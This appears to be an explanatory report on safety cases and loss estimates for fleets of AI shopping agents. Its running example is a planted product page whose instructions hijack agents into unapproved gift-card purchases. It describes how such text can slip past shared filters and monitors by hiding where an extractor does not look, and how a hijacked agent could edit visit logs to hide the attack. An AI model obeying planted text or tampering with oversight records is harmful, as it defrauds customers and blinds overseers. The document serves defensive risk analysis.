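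### Actions nobody can undo

A refund covers the customer's loss, but the company gets its own money back only if it can cancel the purchase, and it can't do that once the attacker has redeemed a gift card. Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm is irreversible, detecting it afterwards can't bring the risk down to an acceptable level, however good the detection is. For a single agent, the argument goes like this:

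1. Divide the harm into a recoverable part and an irreversible part.
2. Assume that review and rollback can shrink the recoverable part as far as the company likes but don't affect the irreversible part. Only prevention, which makes some irreversible actions impossible, reduces that.
3. Suppose an irreversible event costs at least θ and has a probability p of happening in one run of the agent. The average loss in the worst fraction q of runs is then at least θ × p/q, provided that p is no larger than q.
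4. If this is more than the company is willing to lose, no amount of review or rollback will be enough, and it has to prevent some of these actions.

In their example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and q is 1%, so the loss can't go below about $30,000, far above the $2,500 limit they want to meet. They prove a similar result for a fleet hit by a common event, where neither better detection nor a larger fleet lowers the minimum loss per agent. The company can lower the part of that minimum due to the event by preventing the irreversible action or by exposing fewer agents to the event. Preventing half of the irreversible actions across the fleet has the same effect as preventing all of them for half of the exposed agents.

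A third version concerns monitors that watch the agents. If irreversible events happen at an average rate of Λ, the chance of at least one in a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), whatever the monitors do. At a rate of 0.1% a month, the chance over a year is 1.2%, whether there is one monitor or a hundred.

The algebra is correct, but most of the conclusion is already in step 2, because more review can't reduce irreversible actions if review can't stop them. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks such an action with some probability, the minimum falls in proportion, and that whether it can do so depends on how each system works. In their example, review that blocked 92% of these actions would bring the minimum below $2,500. But that minimum counts each event at $50,000, and their simulated events usually cost more, so review would have to block about 98%.

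The third version similarly assumes that an irreversible action happens instantly, so no one can interrupt it. But if the company holds every gift-card order for two hours before releasing the money, its staff have time to cancel the order. Nagaraj and Lee accept this but count the delay as prevention, because the company has to build it in beforehand. So the disagreement is partly about what to call the delay, and the company mainly needs to know whether it can respond before the action becomes final.

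With a hold of h hours and an attack that the company detects and stops after T hours, the loss is about

$80,000 × (T − h)

or nothing if h is at least as long as T. A two-hour hold lowers the loss from a 6-hour attack to $320,000. Combined with a response within an hour, it lowers the loss to zero, if the staff can tell the attacker's orders from honest ones. Against the $3 scam, which might go unnoticed for three days, it recovers very little. To earn credit for the hold, the company should place test orders and try to cancel them at different times, because a gift-card issuer may release the code earlier than its contract suggests.

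A hold works for payments and outgoing emails, but not when an agent leaks an address through an ordinary request for a web page. The attacker gets the data within a second, and an agent can't browse if every request waits two hours. The company can prevent that leak only by keeping the address from the agent or restricting which sites the agent can contact.

Software can also check an action before it takes effect. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions before the agent reads any outside content. The system then allows a proposed action only if it can trace the action and its details back to that list. If a customer asked for headphones, the system should refuse an order for a gift card. It also plants decoy values in the outside content and blocks any proposed action that includes one, since no permitted action should contain them.

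In the paper's tests, no attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% did on the sixth. This is good evidence that review can intercept some irreversible actions. Review doesn't cover actions that bypass the interfaces registered with the system, or harm that the request permits. If a customer asks for the best headphones under $200, an attacker can still use a web page to persuade the agent that the attacker's headphones are the best. The 0.56% is also an average over attacks, so it doesn't give s for the worst text.

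### Shared filters and stop switches

A control that protects the whole fleet is shared by every agent, so one failure can affect them all. A wording that gets past the injection filter gets past it for every agent, as a faulty rule got past CrowdStrike's validator for every customer. A failure can also stop legitimate work. When Google's shared policy check failed, other services couldn't tell what their users were allowed to do, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis*. The disruption spread to services that depend on Google Cloud.

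The company therefore has to decide what happens when the spending counter stops responding. If the payment service refuses all unapproved orders, an attacker who can crash the counter can stop the fleet. If it lets them through, the same attacker can remove the cap and then start the page attack. Asking customers to approve each order is again the safer choice, as long as the approval system doesn't depend on the counter.

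A stop switch should take effect in the payment service, because a hijacked agent may ignore an instruction to stop. It shouldn't use the same login as the update channel, or an attacker who captures one engineer's account could both send out a malicious update and disable the switch. Anyone who can press the switch can halt 20,000 agents, so the company should record who has access and include the switch in the drills.

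Adding monitors helps less when they share errors, and the formula for traders who share errors also applies to them. Nagaraj and Lee show that if the errors of equally accurate monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors leaves 60% of one monitor's variance, and no number of them can bring it below 50%. A fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four adds almost nothing, because an attacker who falsifies the log deceives all five. If the company fears that an attacker controls one of the monitors, it can use the median of their estimates instead of the average. With many monitors and normally distributed errors, this raises the variance by 57% and so slows detection.

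The company can multiply the credits for two controls only if one attack is unlikely to defeat both. Removal within an hour and a second model that lowers s to 25% would together bring the loss to $50,000, because wording that works on both models doesn't make the page harder to remove. A filter and a monitor that each miss 10% of planted texts would together miss only 1% if they failed independently. But if both rely on the same tool to extract the text from a page, an attacker can get past both by hiding text where the tool doesn't extract it but the agent's model still reads it. The company should assume that the pair misses 10% until it has tested them together on the same attacks.

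## Decide who must answer for the total: deployers, model providers, insurers and supervisors

The shopping company has calculated that the page attack would cost its customers $480,000, which it can afford to refund. Suppose 499 other firms run fleets of the same size, all 500 use the same model and marketplace, and each has calculated that it can afford the same loss. The attacker's page then hijacks 2,400 agents at each firm, or 1.2 million in total, and customers lose $240 million.

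All 500 arguments are sound, because each is about one fleet and each firm can pay. But they leave out anyone who deals with most or all of the firms at once, such as an insurer that has sold policies to most of them, or a card network that receives 1.2 million disputed payments in the same month. The shopping company can count its own agents and cap their combined spending, but nobody can do this for the ten million agents in all 500 fleets, because nobody operates all of them.

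### What each party can see and change

Calculating the total for all the firms requires N, R, s and b, but different parties hold them. A deployer (a firm that puts agents to work) knows its own b because it sets the permissions. The marketplace can estimate R from its records of visits. The model provider can see how many firms use the model, and it could test s for all of them.

| Party | Can see | Can't see | Can change |
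|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own agents' permissions, orders and page visits | Other firms' agents | Permissions, spending limits, a cap on its own fleet |
| Model provider | Requests from all its customers, and any text that recurs in them | Whether a payment went through | The model, and filters that apply to every customer |
| Tool operator | Every call to its tool, and what the tool returned | What the agent did next | What the tool returns, and how often a customer can call it |
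| Marketplace | Visits to each page, and who posted it | What the customer had asked for | Whether the page stays up |
| Payment network | Transfers from every firm's customers to each shop | The page that led to the order | Whether and when the shop gets the money |

A card network would probably stop a new shop long before it had taken $240 million, so suppose the attacker divides the orders among 240 shops. Each firm's customers then place ten orders with each shop, which the firm could easily overlook. The network sees 5,000 orders for each shop, worth $1 million. If the network held back everything above $50,000 on a new shop's first day, the attacker would get at most $12 million. But an honest new shop with a very good first day would also have to wait for its money.

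The model provider has the best view of the attack, because it could notice the same planted text in requests from hundreds of firms and block it for all of them at once. But some business customers' contracts forbid the provider to store their requests. The provider also wouldn't have to pay the $240 million, so it has little financial reason to look for the attack. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that model providers promise to cover only a narrow range of claims, mainly about intellectual property and the model's output, because they won't accept open-ended liability for everything their customers build.

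*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests two controls that would work across firms. "Circuit breakers" would slow down or isolate whole populations of agents when they behave abnormally, much as a stock exchange halts trading. An identity system for agents that different organisations could recognise would help a payment network tell agents' orders from people's. Current defences, such as limits on how often a customer can call a model, mostly help individual organisations manage their own load. Nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents depends on the same model providers, cloud companies, tools or data sources.

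The payment network is the best candidate to enforce a limit on the total amount of money stolen, because every transfer goes through it. It couldn't limit address leaks or file deletions, so the model provider or a tool operator would have to do that.

### How insurers handle accumulation

Insurers have a direct reason to add up losses across firms. They call the problem accumulation: many policies pay out because of one cause.

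Suppose one insurer covers all 500 firms against the page attack and charges each $70,000 a year, or $35 million in total. Each firm has a 10% chance of suffering an attack in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, costing $24 million, and in 99 years out of 100 it will have no more than about 66, costing $32 million. If one attack hits every firm together, the average is still $24 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in nine years out of ten and $240 million, almost seven years of premiums, in the other.

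To find out which case it is in, the insurer has to count its exposure by cause. If it records only industry and revenue, the 500 firms may look well spread, since some sell travel and others groceries. If it also records which model each firm uses, it finds that they all use the same one. Few insurers can do this count today. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in "silent coverage", policies that never mention AI but might cover harm it causes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide more than 80% of the models that businesses use through an API, according to the same work.

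A count shows how many policies one cause could hit, but not how much each would pay. Insurers use scenarios to estimate that. A useful scenario defines the event, explains how it spreads from firm to firm, and estimates the largest plausible loss and the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years. It also shows how much of the loss the insurer could pass on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have built such scenarios for cyber attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that the industry still needs many of them for AI.

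Insurers mostly rely on low limits and exclusions. Policies written specifically for AI pay at most $50 million. If the insurer in the example limited each firm's policy to $250,000, it would pay at most $125 million for the attack, and the firms would have to pay the other $115 million. Limits like this protect the insurer but don't reduce the $240 million total.

Exclusions can move the whole loss back to the firms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists several that insurers have filed:

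- Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, issued forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies from 1 January 2026. Any insurer that uses its forms can adopt them.
- W. R. Berkley filed a broader "absolute" exclusion in late 2025, for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and people who manage money for others.
- AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others filed their own versions.

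The list comes from public filings, product pages and press reports, but a court would look at the exact wording of the policy. That wording could matter a great deal when a planted page causes the loss. Insurers can exclude losses caused by a failure of the model provider, but it may be unclear whether the provider's model failed by obeying the page or the shopping company failed by letting the agent buy gift cards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which recommends this exclusion for now, warns that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's fault from a mistake in how the customer set it up. The firm and its insurer might then argue about the cause for years.

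They could also argue about how many events there were. Suppose the company's policy pays for losses above $10,000 per event. If the page attack counts as one event, the insurer pays $470,000. If it counts as 2,400 thefts of $200, every theft is below $10,000 and the insurer pays nothing. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. A policy can settle this beforehand, for example by defining all losses from the same planted text as one event.

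### Whether accumulation is manageable

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes accumulation risk from AI as "currently low or manageable through exclusions". It argues that most deployments are still narrow, the market is young, and attacks that could hit every agent at once have so far been demonstrations that caused no major loss. Providers also patch flaws quickly, and most developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. The paper predicts that the risk will grow quickly as firms depend more on a few providers and give agents more important work.

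The second provider is a good defence against an outage but not against the planted page. The first model stays online throughout the attack and appears to work normally, so the developers have no reason to switch.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon is more worried. He told the Financial Times, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that causes correlated losses at many. The paper also argues that dependence on a few models breaks two conditions for ordinary insurance: that customers' losses are independent, and that customers are willing to pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. None of the 26 products and exclusions it examined covers the combined loss across many policyholders.

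These views differ less than they seem to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also lists Kalinich among its many authors, though that doesn't mean he endorses every claim in it. Exclusions can make accumulation manageable for an insurer because they leave the correlated loss with someone else, so "manageable" is little reassurance that the 500 firms could survive the attack. The paper's lead author also works for a company that sells insurance for AI agents, so he has an interest in concluding that the risk is insurable.

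*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private insurers could cover a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. Even if every agent at all 500 firms lost its full $200, the total would be $2 billion. Insurers together could pay that, provided no single insurer had unknowingly taken on too much of it.

Insurers could share the risk through a pool, or sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined event happens. But nobody has agreed on a measurable trigger for an AI catastrophe. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* suggests a provider's outage or the withdrawal of a model, but notes that these may not match the insured losses. The planted page would cause neither an outage nor a withdrawal. The paper expects insurers to add limits on combined losses, and exclusions for failures at a provider, well before any government agrees to cover the largest losses.

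### Why firms may spend too little on prevention

If insurers don't cover the total harm, firms' own precautions may not keep it small either. Nagaraj and Lee argue that firms protect themselves too little when an attack on one can spread to others, because each firm pays for its own prevention while its neighbours get part of the benefit.

The model works for any network of firms, but two are enough to show the argument. Suppose direct attacks would cost each firm L = $300,000 a year if it did nothing. Each attack on one firm causes, on average, t = 0.5 further attacks on the other, and these can spread back. A firm can remove a share c of the danger from direct attacks, for example by making some actions impossible for its agents. This costs Kc²/2 a year, where K = $1 million.

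1. A firm that considers only its own costs counts the attacks that hit it directly and those that spread to the other firm and come back. Its cheapest choice is c = (L/K) / (1 − t²), which is 40%.
2. If the two firms minimised their combined costs, they would also count the attacks each passes on to the other. The cheapest choice is then c = (L/K) / (1 − t), or 60%.

The table gives one firm's yearly cost, including both losses and prevention.

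| | Other firm removes 40% | Other firm removes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm removes 40% | $440,000 | $400,000 |
| This firm removes 60% | $460,000 | $420,000 |

Both firms would be better off at 60% than at 40%, but whatever the other firm does, each saves $20,000 by staying at 40%. Nagaraj and Lee stress that this differs from a failure to coordinate, where firms would do more if they knew that others would too. They conclude that only cutting the links between firms or setting a mandatory minimum can close the gap. They would set the minimum higher for firms from which an attack can spread further, even if those firms are at little risk themselves.

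The list of remedies should also include liability rules and contracts with penalties. A firm that had to pay for the losses it passed on would choose 60% in its own interest, so liability rules could have the same effect as the listed remedies if courts could trace the losses. Two firms could also agree on a contract with penalties, though 500 firms would find that much harder.

The argument also assumes links between the shopping firms that may not exist. If every agent reads the page for itself and no attack spreads between firms, t is zero and the gap disappears. The marketplace's search ranking could still link the firms if one firm's hijacked orders make the page more prominent for the others.

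A weaker version of the problem exists even without links. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, half the benefit of prevention comes from blocking harm and half from making an attack less worthwhile, so that the attacker tries less hard. A single shopping firm would get almost none of the second half. If it made its own fleet immune, the attacker's takings would fall from $240 million to $239.52 million, too small a drop to make the attacker give up. The firm would still save its own $480,000, so it has good reason to protect itself but little reason to pay for anything that mainly discourages attacks on everyone.

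### Objections to limiting dependence on one model

Nagaraj and Lee's main recommendation is to limit firms' dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. If 250 of the 500 firms moved to a second model that didn't obey the planted text, the loss would fall from $240 million to $120 million.

This move could cost more than it saves. Suppose the second model is slightly worse at shopping, and its mistakes cost each customer one cent a day. Across the 250 firms' five million agents, that is about $18 million a year. If the attack comes once every ten years, the move saves an average of $12 million a year. Firms would also have to test every change on another model and train staff to run it. A supervisor might still accept the extra cost to avoid a $240 million loss in one day, but it should know how much customers would pay.

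As in a single fleet, adding a second model can raise the loss if that model is easier to hijack. If it follows the planted text 80% of the time, the 500 firms lose $360 million. The change would still count as an improvement under a rule based only on how many firms use each model.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that a popular shared model may also be the best-protected target. Its provider can fix a flaw for all 500 firms at once, while firms on several models would have to wait for several providers. A limit on shared dependence therefore makes most sense when a second model of similar quality exists and tests show that attacks rarely transfer to it. Otherwise, a limit on payments to new shops would probably reduce the loss at a lower cost.

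### What current rules ask

The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing harm across many deployments. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce such risks at EU level.

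The page attack fits part of this definition, because one model's weakness reaches ten million agents through 500 firms. But a provider could argue that the weakness isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since less capable models also follow planted instructions. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, however many firms deploy it. The European Commission can also designate other models, and one of its criteria is the number of business users. The Act presumes a high impact at 10,000 business users in the EU. The 500 firms would fall far short of that, even though they run ten million agents.

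The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks for providers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, so a provider could include the mass hijacking of its customers' agents, which the Code doesn't name. The AI Act and the Code also provide for reports of serious incidents, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that much of this information will go only to the authorities. If one attack stole $200 from each of 500 firms, every firm might reasonably decide that its own loss wasn't serious enough to report.

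Financial supervisors have more experience with shared failures. In 2011 guidance on model risk, US regulators asked each bank to examine and monitor the models it relies on. Nagaraj and Lee consider this the wrong level of oversight for agents that share a model. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for work on AI scenarios in finance, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the same call to the Bank and to catastrophe modelling firms. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, more than 20 US states had adopted a model bulletin on AI by spring 2026, but it covers insurers' own use of AI, not the AI losses they might have to pay for.

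A supervisor could estimate the total by giving every firm the same scenario, as it already does with banks. It might ask all 500 firms what they would lose if a text that 40% of agents obey stayed on the marketplace's busiest page for 6 hours. The answers would add up to about $240 million, which the supervisor could compare with what insurers and payment companies can handle. If each firm chose its own worst case instead, the total would combine losses from 500 different attacks that might never happen together. However, a bank supervisor can require answers from banks and insurers but usually not from a shopping company.

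## Write the fleet-level argument and test it as a reviewer would

The shopping company now has a figure for each part of its argument, some measured and others assumed. A written safety case should let a reviewer who took no part in the work tell which of these figures the conclusion depends on.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "one customer's agents can spend at most $200 in any 24 hours". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a log of test orders. The argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports the claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also lists side claims, which give extra justification for an argument, and defeaters, which are doubts about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. Engineers often draw these parts as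 a tree with the main claim at the top. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) uses a version called goal structuring notation, in which rectangles hold the claims and parallelograms hold the strategy for supporting them.

It's easy to leave out the argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a safety case for AI that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no reasoning to connect the two. The shopping company would make the same mistake if it wrote "at most 30% of the agents read the page" and attached last year's page visits without explaining why those visits are a guide to a page that an attacker has designed to attract agents. Without such reasoning, a case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps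 a decision.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires anyone writing a case to look for and record defeaters, which are doubts about the argument, because people tend to notice whatever confirms their own argument. A rebutting defeater, such as a record of a customer who lost $400 in a day, shows that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows only that the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example because all the test orders went through the same server. The company can answer a defeater by adding a claim, adding evidence or explaining why the defeater doesn't apply, a pattern described in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

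### How other industries check that backups don't fail together

Safety standards often require a common cause analysis, according to *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015). In this analysis, engineers trace the effects of a single event instead of assuming that faults are independent. For example, debris from a burst aircraft engine may destroy several parts at once, including a component and its backup.

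Nuclear engineers do the same for software. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis* (2020) advises them to determine how different the redundant programs are before looking for shared failures, or to state explicitly that they are assuming the programs differ. Some designers skip this. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) examined an information system for reactor operators whose two redundant divisions could fail from the same cause because they lacked diverse hardware and software. The designers had counted on two other systems as backups. That may be reasonable for the plant as a whole, but it doesn't make the two divisions independent of each other.

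*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) shows how engineers estimate the beta factor (β), the share of failures that hit a whole group of components, for part of a system that shuts down a reactor. They score the group on eight factors, including diversity, separation, testing and safety culture, then add and scale the scores to get β. It came to 4.5% for hardware and 42.9% for software, and more than half of the software figure came from the score for redundancy and diversity. For one set of processors, the analysts didn't consider failures of smaller subgroups because every processor had the same software and received the same inputs. Similarly, 20,000 shopping agents that run one release and read one page have the same software and inputs.

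Separately built parts can still fail together, as the coding agents' missile-interceptor programs did. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls this a robust result, which experiments sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry have replicated. For groups of AI agents that vote on an action, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recommends measuring how many votes can land on the same wrong answer rather than relying on the number of different models or providers. The equivalent measure for the shopping company is the largest share of the fleet that one text can hijack.

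Even a small shared weakness can outweigh everything else. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) makes this point about protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If a common cause defeats two barriers with probability q_cc, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then both fail with probability

q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

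The filter and the monitor share a text extractor. If the extractor lets 2% of planted texts past both, and each independently misses 10% of the rest, together they miss about 3%. If the company improved both until each missed only 1% of the rest, together they would still miss just over 2%. Giving the monitor a different extractor would help more.

### What safety cases for AI agents cover

Safety cases for AI are new, and the recent ones mostly address a different problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. According to The Indian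 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover this kind of training but not deployment, so they don't apply to a fleet of shopping agents already in use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi's highlights from the guidelines include pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and ask why, and a check that the list of remaining risks is complete. Somebody could raise mass failure at either step, but it isn't among the highlighted headings.

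Safety cases are now part of OpenAI's process, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI now judges whether its layers of protection are sufficient together. It also has its strongest models try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, which is a sensible test after hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. But this test would not catch 20,000 shopping agents that obey instructions planted in the same product page, because those agents never need to contact each other.

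*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed worked example. In it, a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The danger is that the agent itself schemes against the company. The top claim covers one configured system for three months.

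Barrett and colleagues had hoped to build on a safety case by Google DeepMind, the model's maker, but it was of little use to RobotCorp. It applied only to deployment inside Google, with Google's own oversight, and still had unresolved defeaters. It also ruled out only "severe harm", which Barrett and colleagues take to mean more than $1 billion. The shopping company's $4 million loss is 1/250 of that amount, so such a case wouldn't rule it out. Barrett and colleagues recommend that model providers supply component safety cases, as makers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways do. These would include the conditions of use, the known ways of failing and test results for an exact version. If a provider also measured how often one fixed text works on many copies of its agent, the 500 firms wouldn't each have to measure it themselves.

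Existing work on joint failure doesn't add up losses over a fleet. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different safety techniques fail together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) comes closer. It covers groups of agents that must agree before an action goes ahead, and points out that different models still fail together when they use the same corrupted search index or tool. The remedy is to group agents by where their information comes from, much as data centres spread copies of a file over machines with different power supplies. But the agents in a quorum contribute to one decision, while the shopping agents make 20,000 decisions that each cost money.

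### The shopping company's case

Suppose the company could raise $1 million within a week to refund its customers, but not $4 million. It uses the figures from its earlier estimates and writes the following claims, with supporting claims indented:

- Top claim: in any 24 hours, a planted text costs customers at most $1 million in spending they haven't approved.
  - Cap: in any 24 hours, all the agents together can spend at most $700,000 without approval.
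  - Common causes: the inventory lists every shared part through which an attacker could hijack more than 1,000 agents.
  - Sum: a tested text on a busy product page costs customers at most $480,000.
    - Per-agent bound: one customer's agents can spend at most $200 in any 24 hours without approval.
    - Reach: at most 30% of the fleet reads the page before the staff block it, 6 hours after it appears.
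    - Success share: at most 40% of those agents obey.

The top claim follows directly from the cap. The payment service counts every unapproved order, whatever led the agent to place it, and stops at $700,000. This argument doesn't depend on reach or success share, but the company needs both to estimate what a plausible attack would cost and to show how much the top claim depends on the cap. Without the cap, the same text in the price-search server's responses would cost $1.6 million at the assumed success share, and the top claim would be false.

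| Claim | Evidence it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The claims below, and a bank's written commitment to lend $1 million | Spending that the cap doesn't count |
| Cap | 20,000 simultaneous test orders of $200, of which the service approves at most 3,500 | Servers that share their totals only once a minute |
| Common causes | An inventory taken from the running system, checked by switching parts off | A shared role, gateway or data feed that isn't on the list |
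| Per-agent bound | Test orders before and after midnight, after restarts and from helper agents | An open session with a shop that has stored the customer's card |
| Reach | Records of page visits, and unannounced drills | A busier page, or a slower response |
| Success share | A test with fixed wording on 200 new customers for each model | A text that more than 40% of agents obey |
| Sum | The bound, reach and success share for the same attack | Losses that grow faster than the number of agents |

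The cap has to run on a single counter, because servers with separate totals could overshoot it by enough to break the top claim.

The shopping company should decide before the tests what result would count as a pass. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves such thresholds to practitioners, and a company that chooses them afterwards can choose ones it has already met. The paper also shows how a method for weighing evidence can leave out an important doubt. In its example, the method weighs the evidence that monitors can detect the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, but not the doubt about whether they would detect it in time. Every hour of the page attack costs $80,000, so the shopping company has to address that doubt in a separate claim.

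The sum also depends on simplifications. Barrett and colleagues recommend listing such simplifications and asking whether each is true enough for the decision. For an upper limit, it is fine to assume that every hijacked agent spends its full $200, but not that the attacker plants only one page, because someone with ten seller accounts can plant ten.

### The reviewer's tests

The quickest test is to multiply b by N and ask whether the company could bear the result. Here it is $4 million, four times what the company can raise, so the per-agent bound can't support the top claim alone. A reviewer should then ask what happens after the first 24 hours. On an ordinary day, the cap lets an attacker take about $400,000, so the total reaches $1.2 million by the third day even though the top claim has been true throughout. The company can add a claim that its staff will notice the extra spending and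 stop it by the end of the second day, which would hold the loss to about $800,000. The new claim needs its own drills, because an attacker who stays just below the cap never triggers it.

To find hidden assumptions of independence, the reviewer can look for every place where the argument multiplies two shares or probabilities and ask for evidence of how the two are related. The sum passes this test only if its reach and success share describe the same attack. The reviewer can ask for the same kind of evidence when a company claims credit for using two models, two cloud accounts or two filters. Having different suppliers is a reason to test whether they fail independently, but it doesn't show that they do.

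Next, for each entry in the inventory, the reviewer supposes that an attacker controls it and crosses out every claim that would then be false. Controlling the marketplace page defeats no claims, because the case already allows for it. Controlling the payment service defeats both the per-agent bound and the cap, which leaves nothing to support the top claim. Controlling the update channel has the same effect if the engineer's login that releases agent software can also change the payment service. To prevent this, the company can require a different login and a second engineer for changes to the payment service, and the reviewer can ask someone to try making a change with only the release login.

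A backup for the cap would help only if it were independent of the cap. Suppose the company asks its card processor, another firm, to refuse further unapproved orders once they total $1 million in a day. The processor has its own staff, servers and software. But if it relies on the payment service to tell it which orders the customer has approved, a fault that marks every order as approved lets orders past both limits. To avoid this, the processor would have to get approval directly from the customer.

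The evidence can be vulnerable to the same attack as the system. Barrett and colleagues warn that an agent working inside an organisation could interfere with the assurance process. If a hijacked shopping agent can edit the record of page visits, it can make the attack's reach look small and hide the attack from the staff who are supposed to notice it. The agents should therefore have no way to change that record.

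Growth can break the case even if nothing about the agents changes. When the fleet doubles to 40,000:

- N × b rises to $8 million.
- The page attack costs $960,000, if the same share of agents reads the page.
- Honest customers spend $600,000 on an ordinary day and $1.2 million on the busiest, so the old cap would interrupt them. To keep the same headroom, the company would have to raise it to $1.4 million, which is more than the top claim allows.

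A larger fleet is also a more attractive target. The company should therefore state in the top claim the largest fleet size the case covers, and reopen the case before exceeding that size.

Replacing the model affects fewer claims. The per-agent bound and the cap hold whatever model the agents use, but the success share and the inventory's row for the model go out of date. Barrett and colleagues' rule for RobotCorp is that if the company moves from Gemini 2.5 to the next version, the agent loses permission to add code to the product until the company has revalidated the case. Until the shopping company has repeated its tests, it could similarly require approval for every order from the new model.

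### Is a limit on each agent enough?

The per-agent bound is enough for many companies. If a company can bear a loss of $1 million and each agent can lose at most $200, the bound is sufficient for up to 5,000 agents. A business with 50 agents could lose at most $10,000. Neither company needs to estimate how attackers or models will behave, and engineers can check the whole argument by testing ordinary software. The company with 20,000 agents could use the same simple argument if it lowered the limit to $50 per agent, though its customers would have to approve many more orders. Otherwise it can enforce the cap, which it tests in much the same way. A longer case also leaves more room for mistakes, and a reviewer may trust a table of estimates more than it deserves.

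This reasoning works when the total loss is the sum of the individual losses and the limits hold for all the agents at once. It doesn't work for a shared API key, the small shop's overloaded website or an insurer that covers all 500 firms.

The opposing view is that the company shouldn't rely on any estimate of reach or success share, and that the only safe value for both R and s is 1, because an attacker can respond to whatever an estimate assumes. The attacker can try more texts than the testers did, draw more agents to the page with a low price, or steal smaller amounts so that the theft lasts longer. Attackers can also write a text for the particular task an agent is doing. *ARGUS* (2026) tests defences against attacks of this kind and reports a better balance between security and usefulness than existing defences achieve. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't limit what the next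 attacker can do.

That is right for the top claim. If both are 1, the total is N × b or the cap, whichever is lower. Someone who distrusts all estimates and someone who thinks simple limits are enough would therefore ask for the same evidence, which for this fleet is the tests of the cap.

Measuring is still useful despite this objection. The company's test can't prove that the success share is low, but if 40% of agents obey one text, a claim of 10% is wrong. The test may also show that a second model isn't worth its price. The company can also enforce a limit on reach instead of estimating it. If its page-reading tool opens any one new listing at most 1,000 times a day across the whole fleet, that listing can cost at most $200,000 a day. An attacker can still post more listings, but has to do more work for each additional $200,000.

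Some harms have no counter like the one in the payment service. If each agent knows its customer's address, a planted text could expose all 20,000 addresses. Even if only an estimated 12% of agents would obey one text, a better text could hijack more of them. The company therefore has to decide whether it could accept the exposure of every address. If it couldn't, it should keep the addresses from the agents or run fewer agents.
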